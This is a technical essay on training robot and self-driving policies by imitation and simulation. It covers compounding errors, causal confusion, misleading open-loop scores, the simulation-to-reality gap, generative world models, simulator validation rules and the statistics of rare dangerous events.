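*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that imitation can produce errors that grow as the policy acts, even on a stable machine, meaning one that settles back after a push both on its own and under the expert's control. The expert's recordings stay near the ideal path, so they don't show how the expert would correct deviations in some directions. The policy's corrections in those directions may be wrong and push the machine further off. On the hardest such systems, a smooth policy with bounded randomness has an error in use that is exponentially larger, in $T$, than its error on the recordings. On one system built to be hard,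 sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

These worst cases don't show that ordinary robots behave so badly, but they help to explain two common design choices. One is to generate actions from noise, as flow matching does. The other is action chunking, in which the policy plans a stretch of commands and carries out several before it replans. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, each reduced the compounding of errors. Ai and colleagues' policy, π0.7, plans 50 commands and executes 15 or 25 of them before replanning, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of its robots. Longer chunks delay replanning, which matters in driving because a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in half a second.

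Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the ideal path. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) get this spread by adding noise to some of the expert's runs. These runs can teach a policy more than perfect ones because they include corrections in the directions where errors compound fastest.

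### Recording recoveries

Robot operators can record recoveries by starting a demonstration with the gripper in the wrong place, or by keeping the recordings in which they fumbled and recovered, as the developers of π0 did for pretraining. Swerving a car towards the kerb to collect such data would be dangerous, but engineers can calculate what a recovery would look like. In 2018, Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of Waymo did this for a driving network called ChauffeurNet. They shifted the car's position in recorded drives and fitted a smooth path back to the original route, which gave the network examples of returning to its lane.

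This works for small shifts because the geometry of a car's path is simple. It is harder to do for a robot that bumps a bowl, because engineers would have to know where the bowl would have slid. Even for cars, the other drivers in the recording keep doing what they did, although a real driver might brake if the car beside her drifted.

### Takeovers and practice

Human takeovers adapt DAgger to machines that can break things. An expert watches the policy run and takes the controls when it goes wrong. The recording then shows how to recover from a situation that the policy itself got into, and the expert feels the machine respond. To train π\*0.6, a policy that folds laundry and makes espresso, Amin and colleagues combined such corrections with the policy's unassisted attempts.

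They don't think corrections are enough. Taking over disrupts the run, experts intervene with uneven quality, and a correction does little to make the robot faster. The robot therefore also learns from its own attempts by reinforcement learning. Every time step earns a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. A second network learns to predict the total reward still to come, $V(o_t)$, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The "advantage" of an action is how much better the next $N$ steps turned out than this network predicted:

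$$A=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts that an espresso will take another 100 seconds. The robot then grips the portafilter, the handled filter that holds the coffee, at a bad angle, and one second later the prediction is 130 seconds. With a reward of −1 per second, the advantage is $-1-130+100=-31$. This penalizes the bad grip, even though the trouble appears only when the robot tries to insert the filter into the machine.

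Amin and colleagues then train the policy on all the data, good and bad, with a text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the policy is used, it always receives the positive label. A method that instead gives poor actions less weight produced slower policies from the same data.

| Task | Attempts in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 unassisted | over 90% success, 50% more items an hour |
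| Assembling boxes | 600 unassisted, 360 with takeovers | about 90% success at folding and at labelling, twice as many boxes an hour |
| Folding one T-shirt, collar up | 600 unassisted | 97% success |

The company ran these tests itself, but they show that a robot can improve on its demonstrations with a modest amount of practice. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds for a garment and ten minutes for a box, so a round of practice took at most about 17 robot-hours for the laundry and 160 for the boxes, a tiny share of the hours in pretraining. People still had to reset the scene after each attempt, and the box-folding robot became slower after the first round before it sped up.

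A failed attempt at these jobs may crumple a box or spill some coffee, but no company could let a car learn about school buses by driving past them and scoring the result. A driving company can still learn from takeovers, since a safety driver or an owner may brake before any harm occurs, but these corrections need checking. Amin and colleagues label every human correction as good, on the assumption that experts always correct well. That assumption can fail, as when a remote worker in Austin wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

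Developers also measure progress by counting takeovers, though the count depends partly on how patient the person watching is. Physical Intelligence reports that adding data from a partner company, Weave, to pretraining halved the number of interventions per load of laundry and cut runs of missed grasps by 42%.

### Keeping the failures

Ai and colleagues took labelling further with π0.7, which they trained on clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts and runs from tests of earlier models, including the practice runs of π\*0.6. Each recording could carry labels for its length, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and the stretches in which the robot made a mistake. When they run the policy, they set these labels to quality 5, no mistakes, and a length shorter than about 85% of the recordings of that task.

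The team tested these labels on laundry folding. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the team added poorer demonstrations, while those trained without labels could get worse. Leaving out the runs from earlier models also hurt performance, mostly by making the robot slower.

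If labels made all eight hours of the Chinese coffee-pouring robot's day useful, instead of three, each usable hour would cost over 60% less, before counting the cost of labelling. The spills that the operator at Encord deletes might also be worth keeping. But a robot can learn what to avoid from a failure only if somebody has marked it as a failure, and π0.7 relies on people to mark quality and mistakes.

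### Copying a symptom instead of a cause

A policy can also predict a demonstrator's actions well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, illustrates this problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera can see the light, a network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake. This works almost perfectly on recordings, but when the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking.

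The same thing can happen without a dashboard light, because a driver who is braking now was probably braking a tenth of a second ago. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames a second, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds, to stop for a pedestrian. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it gets 598 of 600 frames right, or 99.7%. When the policy drives, it repeats its own previous action instead, so if it starts in a moving car without braking, it never brakes.

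Expert corrections to the policy's own runs will remove the shortcut of repeating the previous action, because they include moments when the car was not braking and the expert wanted it to brake. Adding more of the original recordings will not help, since the previous action predicts the next one in nearly all of them. Developers can also hide the car's past motion during training, as Bansal and his co-authors did in half of ChauffeurNet's training examples, so that the network has to use information about the road.

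Robots learn related shortcuts. If every recording of a cluttered table shows a robot putting rubbish in one bin and dishes in another, the policy can predict the actions from the table alone and ignore its instructions. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking for dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the dish bin. Earlier models struggled, but π0.7 did much better. When they asked it to move food from the microwave back to the fridge, the reverse of what its training data showed, it succeeded only with the help of generated pictures of each intermediate goal.

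### Why open-loop scores mislead

The policy that never brakes would score 99.7% in an open-loop test, because the test puts the car back where the human driver had it at every frame. This resetting hides compounding errors. For example, one policy might wobble 10 cm to either side but always steer back to the middle of the lane, while another drifts 5 cm to the left every second and never corrects. In a test that resets the car each second, the drifting policy has half the error, but after 30 seconds of real driving it is 1.5 metres off course.

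Experiments have also found that a model can predict recorded driving accurately and still drive badly. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found that two networks with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove in simulation. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives that also allows closed-loop simulation. The network that predicted the human driver's path most accurately received the centre line of its route but no information about other road users. That can be enough to predict a path a few seconds ahead, but not to drive safely in traffic.

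Open-loop tests also count harmless differences as errors. If the human driver overtook a parked van at once and the policy would wait two seconds for more room, the distance between their paths is large although both are safe. Zheng and colleagues found a power law on recordings but not in closed-loop simulation, which fits this pattern. The *HumanScale* results for robots also fit it, since a modest drop in prediction error went with a far larger gain in success on real hardware.

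Low prediction error is weak evidence that a policy can drive, because the policy's mistakes don't affect what happens next in the test. Prediction error is still a useful and easy way to compare similar networks, and in Waymo's scaling experiments it fell along with the simulated failure rate. Codevilla and colleagues found that choosing better test recordings and a better error measure made it more informative.

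### Whether language models have the same problem

Language models also read back their own output as they write. On their company's website, Amin and colleagues argue that compounding errors are less of a problem for these models because a language model's output is static, whereas a robot keeps interacting with its surroundings. Theoretical work gives this some support. Foster and colleagues treat text generation as imitation and found in small experiments that performance depended little on length, though the results were less clear than in their control tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that with discrete choices, such as words, errors compound at most polynomially in the number of steps, whereas with continuous commands they can compound exponentially.

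The contrast is weaker for language models that act as agents. An agent that misreads a file early in a programming job may base the next fifty steps on that mistake and end up in a state that doesn't appear in any recording of human programmers. If each step has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, the agent finishes a 200-step job without such an error only 13% of the time. Training on the agent's own attempts helps for the same reason that practice helps a robot.

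A software agent can practise much more easily than a robot or a car. A developer can save the state of a computer, run a thousand copies of the job at once, score many of them automatically and restore the original files afterwards. The 960 attempts in a round of box assembly needed real robots and cardboard, and people to clear up after each attempt. A car can't undo a collision. Software agents lose part of this advantage when they send payments or change live systems, because restoring a backup doesn't return the money. For those jobs, developers have to find mistakes before deployment, as robot developers do.

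## Simulated data and the gap between simulation and reality

Simulators give robots and cars some of the advantages that software agents have in practising, because a simulated fall or crash does no real damage. But a simulator only calculates the result of each action, and a policy that adapts to errors in those calculations may fail on real hardware.

### Appearance, dynamics and behaviour

A simulator keeps a full description $s_t$ of the scene at time $t$, including the position, speed and weight of every object. At each step it makes three calculations:

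$$o_t\sim p_{\text{sense}}(o\mid s_t),\qquad b_t\sim p_{\text{others}}(b\mid s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p_{\text{move}}(s\mid s_t,a_t,b_t)$$

A simulator calculates the sensor readings $o_t$, the actions $b_t$ of any other people in the scene, and the next state, which depends on their actions and on the policy's action $a_t$. Each calculation can differ from reality, so the gap between simulation and reality has three parts.

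The appearance gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor readings of the same scene. Simulated windows may lack reflections, for example, and a simulated lidar beam may pass through rain that would scatter a real one. The dynamics gap is the difference between the simulated and real physical results of the same action. It comes from contact, friction, materials that bend and motors that respond late. The behaviour gap is the difference between how simulated and real people behave.

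A small dynamics error can be enough to spoil a policy. To hold a glass of mass $m$ between two fingers, a robot has to press each finger against it with a force

$$N\ge\frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction between finger and glass, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 400-gram glass of water needs 3.9 newtons at $\mu=0.5$. If the glass is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.3, it needs 6.5. A policy that learned to press with 4.5 newtons would never drop the simulated glass and would drop every wet one.

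### Which part of the gap matters most

For a walking robot, dynamics matter most. Its policy can work mainly from joint angles and motion sensors, which are easier to simulate than camera images, and the simulation doesn't need to include other people. The physics is also fairly easy to simulate well enough, because engineers know the robot's weight and dimensions from its design, a hard floor barely gives way under a foot, and the policy can correct for a slip with the next step.

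Figure, a humanoid-robot company, trained a walking policy by reinforcement learning, using millions of attempts by a virtual copy of its Figure 02 robot. The physical robot could walk once the company installed that policy, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Skild trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, and it could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn the robot's legs in half. These are company demonstrations without fall rates, but the newsletter reports that basically every humanoid maker now teaches walking this way.

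Handling objects also depends mostly on dynamics, but small errors matter much more. Goldberg attributes the difficulty to contacts that keep changing, slight deformations, and friction that varies with microscopic features of a surface, all of which are hard to measure. If a plug and socket give way by 1 mm under a force of 20 newtons, misplacing the plug by 0.5 mm changes the force by 10 newtons. Plates are stiff and fairly easy to simulate, whereas a spoonful of rice is harder because it has hundreds of grains that push on each other.

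Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by rewarding movements that succeed only because of the simulator's errors. In 2017, a simulated robot learned to hammer with an awkward grip that probably wouldn't have worked in reality, partly because the simulator modeled friction imperfectly.

A car touches the road only through its tyres, which engineers understand well, so errors in simulated dynamics matter mainly on ice and in emergency manoeuvres. Heavy vehicles are harder to model. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, lists poorly modelled gear changes and computing delays among the reasons a simulated self-driving vehicle can stray from the path of the real one. Appearance matters a good deal because the driving policy relies on cameras and lidar. For city driving, the behaviour of other road users is probably the hardest part to simulate. For example, a simulator can render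 a stopped school bus perfectly but mispredict when a child will run out from in front of it.

### Fitting the simulator, varying it and adding real data

Engineers can reduce the dynamics gap by system identification, which means choosing the simulator's settings to match measurements. They send the real robot a sequence of commands, record what happens, run the same commands in simulation, and look for the settings $\xi$ that minimise

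$$\sum_t\lVert s_t^{\text{real}}-s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi)\rVert^2$$

Finding a single setting can be simple. If a mug leaves the gripper at speed $v$ and slides a distance $d$ along the table, its coefficient of friction is $\mu=v^2/(2gd)$. A mug that starts at 0.5 metres a second and stops after 4.2 cm has a coefficient of 0.30. The mug's weight cancels out of this formula, so engineers need another test to measure it. They would also have to repeat the work for a different mug or a wet table.

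Domain randomisation avoids much of this measuring. Instead of looking for the correct settings, developers draw new ones for every simulated attempt, and train the policy to do well on average:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[R(\pi_\theta,\xi)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the total reward and $p(\xi)$ is the range of settings the developers chose. They can vary lighting, textures, camera positions, friction and weight. If the range is wide enough, the real world should be one more variation.

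Randomising over a wide range can make a policy press harder than necessary. If friction varies from 0.2 to 0.8, a policy that cannot tell a wet glass from a dry one has to press with 9.8 newtons to hold them all, and might crush a paper cup. A policy with some memory can instead start gently and press harder when the glass begins to slip. Randomisation also only varies settings that the simulator has. If the simulator models a napkin as a stiff sheet, no choice of weight or friction will make the napkin crumple.

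Developers can also train on a mixture of simulated and real data. A simple estimate shows when this helps. Suppose engineers want to know the force needed to close a drawer. They average $n$ real measurements, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and combine the average with the simulator's answer, which is off by $\beta$. If the simulated answer gets a share $\alpha$ of the weight, the expected squared error is

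$$\alpha^2\beta^2+(1-\alpha)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

and the best share is

$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\beta^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the simulator should get 71% of the weight with ten real measurements and 2% with a thousand. Training a policy is more complicated, but the same reasoning suggests that simulated data is most useful for a new robot or task with few real recordings.

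### An experiment with 5,704 simulated hours

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, tested how much randomisation can achieve without real robot data. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes their policies, which were trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, totalling 5,704 hours, in about 94,200 virtual environments. Most of the policies started from a network pretrained on images and text, so only their action data came entirely from simulation.

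A planning program produced the demonstrations. Unlike a real robot, it had access to the exact position of every object. From a stored list of grips, it ruled out those that would cause a collision or that the arm could not reach, chose one of the rest, and then moved the arm through fixed stages such as approaching, gripping, lifting and placing. If the arm dropped the object, the program started again, and the team gave these retries three times the usual weight in training so that the policies would learn to recover. The team added random noise to the program's commands and varied the lighting, surfaces, friction, weights, cameras and starting poses.

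The program succeeded in about 80% of attempts to pick up objects with one robot arm, but only about 25% of attempts to open things such as drawers with a two-armed robot. Even after the team discarded the failures, each graphics processor produced about 0.88 hours of usable data an hour, while the team estimated that a human operator would produce a third of an hour. Renting the processors cost $2 to $5 per hour of data, or $11,000 to $29,000 for the whole set. Collecting the same amount of data by teleoperation would have cost about $430,000 to $600,000, at the $75 to $105 an hour that HSBC's Corey Chan estimates for China. The computing cost doesn't include the work of building the virtual rooms and writing the planner.

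The team tested policies on a real robot arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office, with 30 attempts per room at tasks such as putting a banana in a bowl. For comparison, it also tested π0 and π0.5, each trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data and then on DROID, a public dataset recorded with the same kind of arm.

| Policy | Source of actions | Simulated picking | Real kitchen, out of 30 | Four real rooms |
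|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | simulation | 93.5% | 21 | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot, current images only | simulation | 92.2% | 26 | 72.5% |
| MolmoBot, longer memory | simulation | 91.3% | 22 | 75.0% |
| MolmoBot-SPOC (small network) | simulation | 70.4% | 11 | not reported |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 (same design as π0) | simulation | 66.2% | 16 | 46.7% |
| π0.5 | real robots | 18.1% | 19 | 39.2% |
| π0 | real robots | 13.5% | 6 | 9.2% |

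The fairest comparison is between π0 and MolmoBot-Pi0, which share a network design. MolmoBot-Pi0, trained on simulated data, succeeded about five times as often across the four rooms, so the data must account for most of the difference. However, the simulated demonstrations were almost all of picking up and placing objects, which is what the tests measured, whereas π0's training covered a much wider range of tasks.

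Camera position also explains part of the advantage. In the kitchen, the camera stood over the robot's shoulder, as in DROID, and MolmoBot beat π0.5 by only 21 successes to 19, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the other three rooms, MolmoBot succeeded in 82% of attempts and π0.5 in 31%. *MolmoB0T* claims that its policies "comfortably outperform" the others even with the familiar camera position, but two of its five policies did worse than π0.5 in the kitchen. The results are still good evidence that training with random camera positions in simulation prepares a robot for real camera positions.

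A policy that opened 77.7% of doors in simulation opened real doors in only two of nine trials, and gripped the handle in four. The team notes that hardware faults hampered the tests. The faults affected five trials, including both successes, but the policy also failed in all four trials without faults.

### Whether variety can make up for inaccurate physics

Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the project, told Understanding AI that the gap was "something we can overcome with large amounts of diversity in simulation". Pathak, the head of Skild, similarly expects that a model that has learned to adapt to enough simulated surroundings and robot bodies will also adapt to the real world. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic, and Goldberg wrote in 2025 that simulation was "notoriously unreliable for robot manipulation".

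The Ai2 results count against Goldberg's view for solid objects on a table, since a policy trained without real robot data did better than policies trained on thousands of hours of it. That policy still failed about one attempt in five, whereas Goldberg's own company sorts parcels with over 99% reliability.

The results only partly support Krishna's explanation. In separate tests of picking up objects, the team changed one factor at a time. Raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 improved success on the real robot. Raising the number of object types from 10 to 100 kept helping in simulation but soon stopped helping in reality, and adding environments made little difference in either. The researchers suggest that the pretrained network could already cope with unfamiliar backgrounds, so variety in shapes and movements mattered more. Each environment also contained several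 rooms, so even the smaller sets were varied. The team didn't test a version without random friction or weights, so the results don't show how much randomising the physics helped.

The team also did not test the tasks over which the two sides disagree most. It worked only with rigid and jointed objects, such as mugs, drawers and doors, and *MolmoB0T* leaves contact-rich manipulation and soft objects for future work. Understanding AI quotes a passage from the paper that lists fitting a peg into a hole, cloth, rope, food, liquids and grains. Ai2's announcement nevertheless describes training "across contact-rich tasks". Roboticists usually use that term for jobs like inserting a plug, where success depends on controlling the forces, although lifting a mug also involves contact.

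More variety will probably help where a simulator has the right equations and only the numbers in them are uncertain. It is less likely to help with a crumpled napkin, because the simulator may leave out part of what determines how the napkin moves. Sensing could make up for some of this. A robot that senses a plug catching on the rim of its socket can wiggle it, even if the simulated forces were somewhat wrong. The sceptics are right that nobody has shown this working across a wide range of such tasks, and *MolmoB0T* acknowledges that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work.

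### Rebuilding a drive from its recording

Developers of self-driving cars can turn a recorded drive into a simulation, often called a digital twin. Software first separates the fixed background from moving things such as cars and pedestrians. It then fits a three-dimensional model to the recorded images. One popular method, Gaussian splatting, fills the scene with millions of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs and adjusts them until images rendered from the model match the recorded ones. The software can then produce images from positions where the car never was.

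This reduces the appearance gap because the street comes from real images, but it works only near the recorded route. If the car passed a parked van on the van's left side, its cameras may never have recorded the right side, so the model has no images from which to reconstruct it. Waymo reports that images from such methods break down when the simulated route differs too much from the original one.

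A simulator also makes cautious driving look dangerous if the other road users simply repeat their recorded movements. Suppose the recorded car and the car behind it were both doing 15 metres a second, 20 metres apart, and in the simulation a new policy brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The car behind will hit the braking car 3.7 seconds later, although a real driver would have slowed down.

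Simulated road users therefore have to react. Engineers can give each one a rule, such as slowing down when the gap ahead becomes too short. They can also train a network to imitate recorded road users, and let every simulated car and pedestrian choose a new action several times a second based on where the others are. These learned road users are policies trained by behaviour cloning, so their errors can compound. They can also be more attentive than real people. If simulated drivers always notice a braking car at once, the simulation will not reproduce the rear-end crashes that abrupt braking causes when drivers are distracted.

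### World models that generate the drive

A world model replaces the simulator's separate calculations with a single network that learns from recordings to predict

$$p_\phi(o_{t+1}\mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\,a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

In typical designs, the network compresses each camera image into a much shorter list of numbers, predicts the next list from the earlier ones and the car's latest action, and turns the prediction back into an image. The driving policy receives that image and chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats without anyone having to program the physics or model the street by hand.

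Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar readings that match the images. Its engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road users and traffic lights, or describe the weather and the time of day in words. The model generates whatever the recording lacks, so Waymo says it stays realistic on routes far from the recorded one.

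Wayve, a British developer, has its own series of world models. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates video for several camera views at once and lets engineers specify the car's motion, the other road users, the weather and the road layout. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was pretrained on ten times as much data. Wayve claims that tests inside GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving and that it now rejects a fifth as many generated tests as before.

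These claims are hard to assess. Waymo's announcement includes videos of tornadoes and flooded streets but no measurement of how similarly its cars behave in generated and real scenes. James doesn't give the starting rate for the fivefold drop in rejected tests, so it could be a drop from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. James also gives no figures for the agreement with real driving.

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. The brief also warns of a "visual plausibility trap", in which a scene looks right although its geometry or physics is wrong. A control policy trained in such a scene learns the error without anyone noticing.

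World models can also fail to keep a scene consistent. Zhang and colleagues report that when Genie 3 was released in 2025, its scenes stayed coherent for only a few minutes. Driving tests often last less than a minute, but even a short test is worthless if a cyclist disappears behind a bus for three seconds and the model generates an empty road when the bus has passed. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations and has built a more efficient version of its model for them.

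### Generating an event that the recordings barely contain

Driving logs contain very few of the events that developers most want to simulate. Urtasun estimates that people have about one life-threatening accident for every 10 million miles they drive. At that rate, they would have about 20 in 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. A model that estimated from 20 examples what share of drivers brake in time could easily be off by 20 percentage points, even if all 20 accidents were of the same kind.

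Pretraining on other video partly fills this gap. Waymo's cars have probably never encountered an elephant on the road, but Waymo's model can simulate one because Genie 3 learned from videos far beyond Waymo's own recordings. This pretraining helps mostly with appearance. The videos contain no readings from Waymo's lidar, so the model has to extrapolate from ordinary traffic to predict the readings an elephant would produce. Similarly, a video of a simulated tornado may show debris flying past but not the sideways force on the car.

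Events that depend on timing are even harder to simulate. If an engineer asks for a child who runs out from in front of a school bus, a model trained mostly on children who cross calmly may generate a child who looks convincing but runs at the wrong speed and becomes visible at the wrong moment. Whether the car can stop depends on both. The result shows what the policy does in one imagined version of the event, but not how often that version happens.

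Developers could check such a model by leaving every recording of one kind of event, such as wrong-way driving, out of its training data, then having it generate that event and comparing the result with those recordings. Waymo's model can also convert real footage from an ordinary dashcam into matching camera and lidar data, so a near miss filmed in Norway could become a test for a car in Phoenix. Waymo considers this its most realistic kind of simulation. The first few seconds of such a test are based on real events, but the model has to generate what happens once the simulated car does something the original driver did not.

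### Why evidence needs a better simulator than training does

Simulated training data can be useful even when it is wrong in places. If friction is too high in some simulated scenes and too low in others, the errors partly cancel out, and trials on a real robot will reveal many of those that remain. When a developer uses simulation to estimate how often a system will fail, an error in the simulator goes straight into the answer. If a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ simulated runs end in failure, the expected squared error in estimating the real failure rate $p$ is

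$$(p_{\text{sim}}-p)^2+\frac{p_{\text{sim}}(1-p_{\text{sim}})}{n}$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the failure rate that an endless number of simulated runs would give. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose a car really fails in 2 of every 10,000 encounters, but half of the failures come from low sun shining into the camera, which the simulator leaves out. A million runs would give an estimate close to 1 in 10,000, with a statistical uncertainty of only about 0.1 in 10,000. The estimate would look very precise and be wrong by half.

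Urtasun therefore distinguishes three uses of simulators. A basic simulator can catch software bugs, and a better one can find situations in which the system fails, but a simulator can support a safety case only if the developer has proved that it is realistic.

### Comparing simulated and real rankings

Robot developers often want to know which of several policies is best, and for that a simulator only has to put them in the right order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

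$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of policies and $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s places in the simulated and real rankings. It equals 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For the seven policies in the Ai2 table, the correlation between simulated picking results and real kitchen results is 0.75. For the six that the team tested in all four rooms, the correlation between simulated picking results and overall real-world results is 0.94. A perfect correlation was unlikely because the policies only had to pick objects up in simulation, but also had to put them in the right place in the real rooms.

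The success rates themselves agreed much less well. π0.5 succeeded in 18% of simulated attempts and 63% of those in the real kitchen. MolmoBot-SPOC, a small network, did far better than π0.5 in simulation but worse in the real kitchen. One reason is that simulated scenes were unfamiliar to π0.5, just as real ones can be to a policy trained in simulation. After some further training on the simulated demonstrations, π0.5's success rate in simulation rose to 48%.

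The simulation results also did not predict which of two policy designs would work better on the real arm. Policies that output target joint positions did much better there than policies that output changes in position, but the two scored about the same in simulation.

Even the scoring rule can change a result. MolmoBot's success rate at putting objects into containers in simulation was 66.4% if success at any moment counted, and 57.7% if the object had to be in the container at the end. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *JoyAI-Sim* that scoring rules, starting positions and inaccurately simulated objects can all shift the measured success rate even if the policy stays the same. Their team at the Chinese retailer JD recreates real tidying tasks, such as clearing a coffee table, in simulation with the same layout, robot, cameras, controls and definition of success. They use the simulated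 tasks to screen policies and make the final decision based on trials with a physical robot.

### Pairing simulated and real runs

Urtasun argues that matching overall statistics is too weak a test of a driving simulator. A simulated truck might brake hard as often as a real one, but for different reasons. The simulated truck might wrongly detect pedestrians in crowds, while the real one mistakes scraps of tyre for obstacles. The totals would match even though the simulator had reproduced none of the real failures.

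Her company, Waabi, instead recreates individual real drives. It copies the other road users, the weather and the road into the simulator, runs the same driving software there, and compares the two paths:

$$\text{realism score}=(1-\text{average relative distance})\times100$$

This is a much more demanding test, and it would be useful for other developers to publish similar ones. But Waabi's score of 99.7% is less conclusive than it sounds. Urtasun doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance driven, a truck that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds could be 1.8 metres out of place on average, about half the width of a lane, and still score 99.7%. She also doesn't give the number of paired runs. Her five examples are lane changes and merges on fast roads, with scores from 99.0 to 99.8%.

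Whatever the scoring formula, paired runs can test a simulator only where there is a real run to compare with. Waabi can repeat a real lane change in simulation, but no one will deliberately crash a truck into a family car to check a simulated crash. Close agreement in ordinary driving gives more reason to trust a simulator in emergencies, but the tyres, sensors and other drivers may all behave differently then. Developers can test some of these separately, for example by measuring emergency braking on a closed track.

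### What regulators ask for

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles accepts simulation as evidence only if the manufacturer shows that it is credible. Guidelines from the United Nations body for vehicle rules take much the same approach. Assessors consider what the simulation can do, how accurate and correct it is, whether people can use it properly, and whether it suits its purpose. The manufacturer must document where its data came from, which software version it used, and what experience its staff have.

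The rules also distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing its results with physical tests to see whether those equations describe reality well enough. The manufacturer has to choose how to measure agreement between the two, and state how close it must be, under which conditions it holds and how much uncertainty remains. For example, a manufacturer that has compared only lane changes in dry weather has no basis for relying on the simulator's results for encounters with school buses in the rain.

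World models don't easily meet these requirements because they have no written equations to verify, and an engineer can use words to request almost any scene, including one far outside the conditions in which the model has been compared with reality. In DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project, Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on how to validate such models for safety evaluation.

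## Rare dangerous events and how developers find, stage or generate them

Developers rely on simulation largely because ordinary driving contains so few of the events they most need to learn from. The industry calls this the "long tail" problem. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) object that the phrase has no agreed definition and that the shape of the tail doesn't matter. They attribute the problem to the tiny probability of safety-critical events, combined with the huge number of ways weather, roads and people's behaviour can vary.

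### Rare, unbalanced and never seen

Rarity refers to how often an event happens in operation, while class imbalance means that a dataset has far more examples of some categories than others. If a dataset has ten million pictures and one in a thousand shows a school bus, it is badly unbalanced but still holds 10,000 pictures of one, and showing those more often in training may be enough. If only one picture in a million shows a child stepping out from in front of a bus, there are ten examples, and repeating them mostly teaches the network to recognise those ten children. Liu and Feng write that rebalancing methods usually cope with ratios below 1,000 to one, while the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one.

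Rebalancing can't help with a novel event, because the data contain no example to repeat. In December 2025, a major power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic, as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* A fleet as large as Waymo's will have encountered single broken traffic lights before, but perhaps never so many at once.

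Developers can estimate the chance that the next unusual scene will be of a kind they haven't seen before, using a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of scenes observed. If engineers sort 2,000 unusual scenes into kinds and find 60 kinds with a single example, the next unusual scene has about a 3% chance of being a new kind. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so it doesn't apply to a new city.

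### How rarity slows learning

To improve a network, a computer repeatedly estimates the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the network's numbers. It takes a batch of $n$ samples and averages the adjustments that would improve the score on each:

$$\tilde\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i,\qquad Y_i=\nabla_\theta f_\theta(X_i)$$

Here $X_i$ is a sample, $f_\theta$ is the score and $Y_i$ is the adjustment for that sample. Liu and Feng divide all possible samples into a normal set $A$ and a critical set $B$, and consider a second estimate that counts only the critical ones:

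$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i\,\mathbb 1_B(X_i)$$

where $\mathbb 1_B$ is 1 for a critical sample and 0 for any other. They define the rarity of the critical set as $r=-\log_{10}P(B)$, so events that make up one sample in a million have $r=6$.

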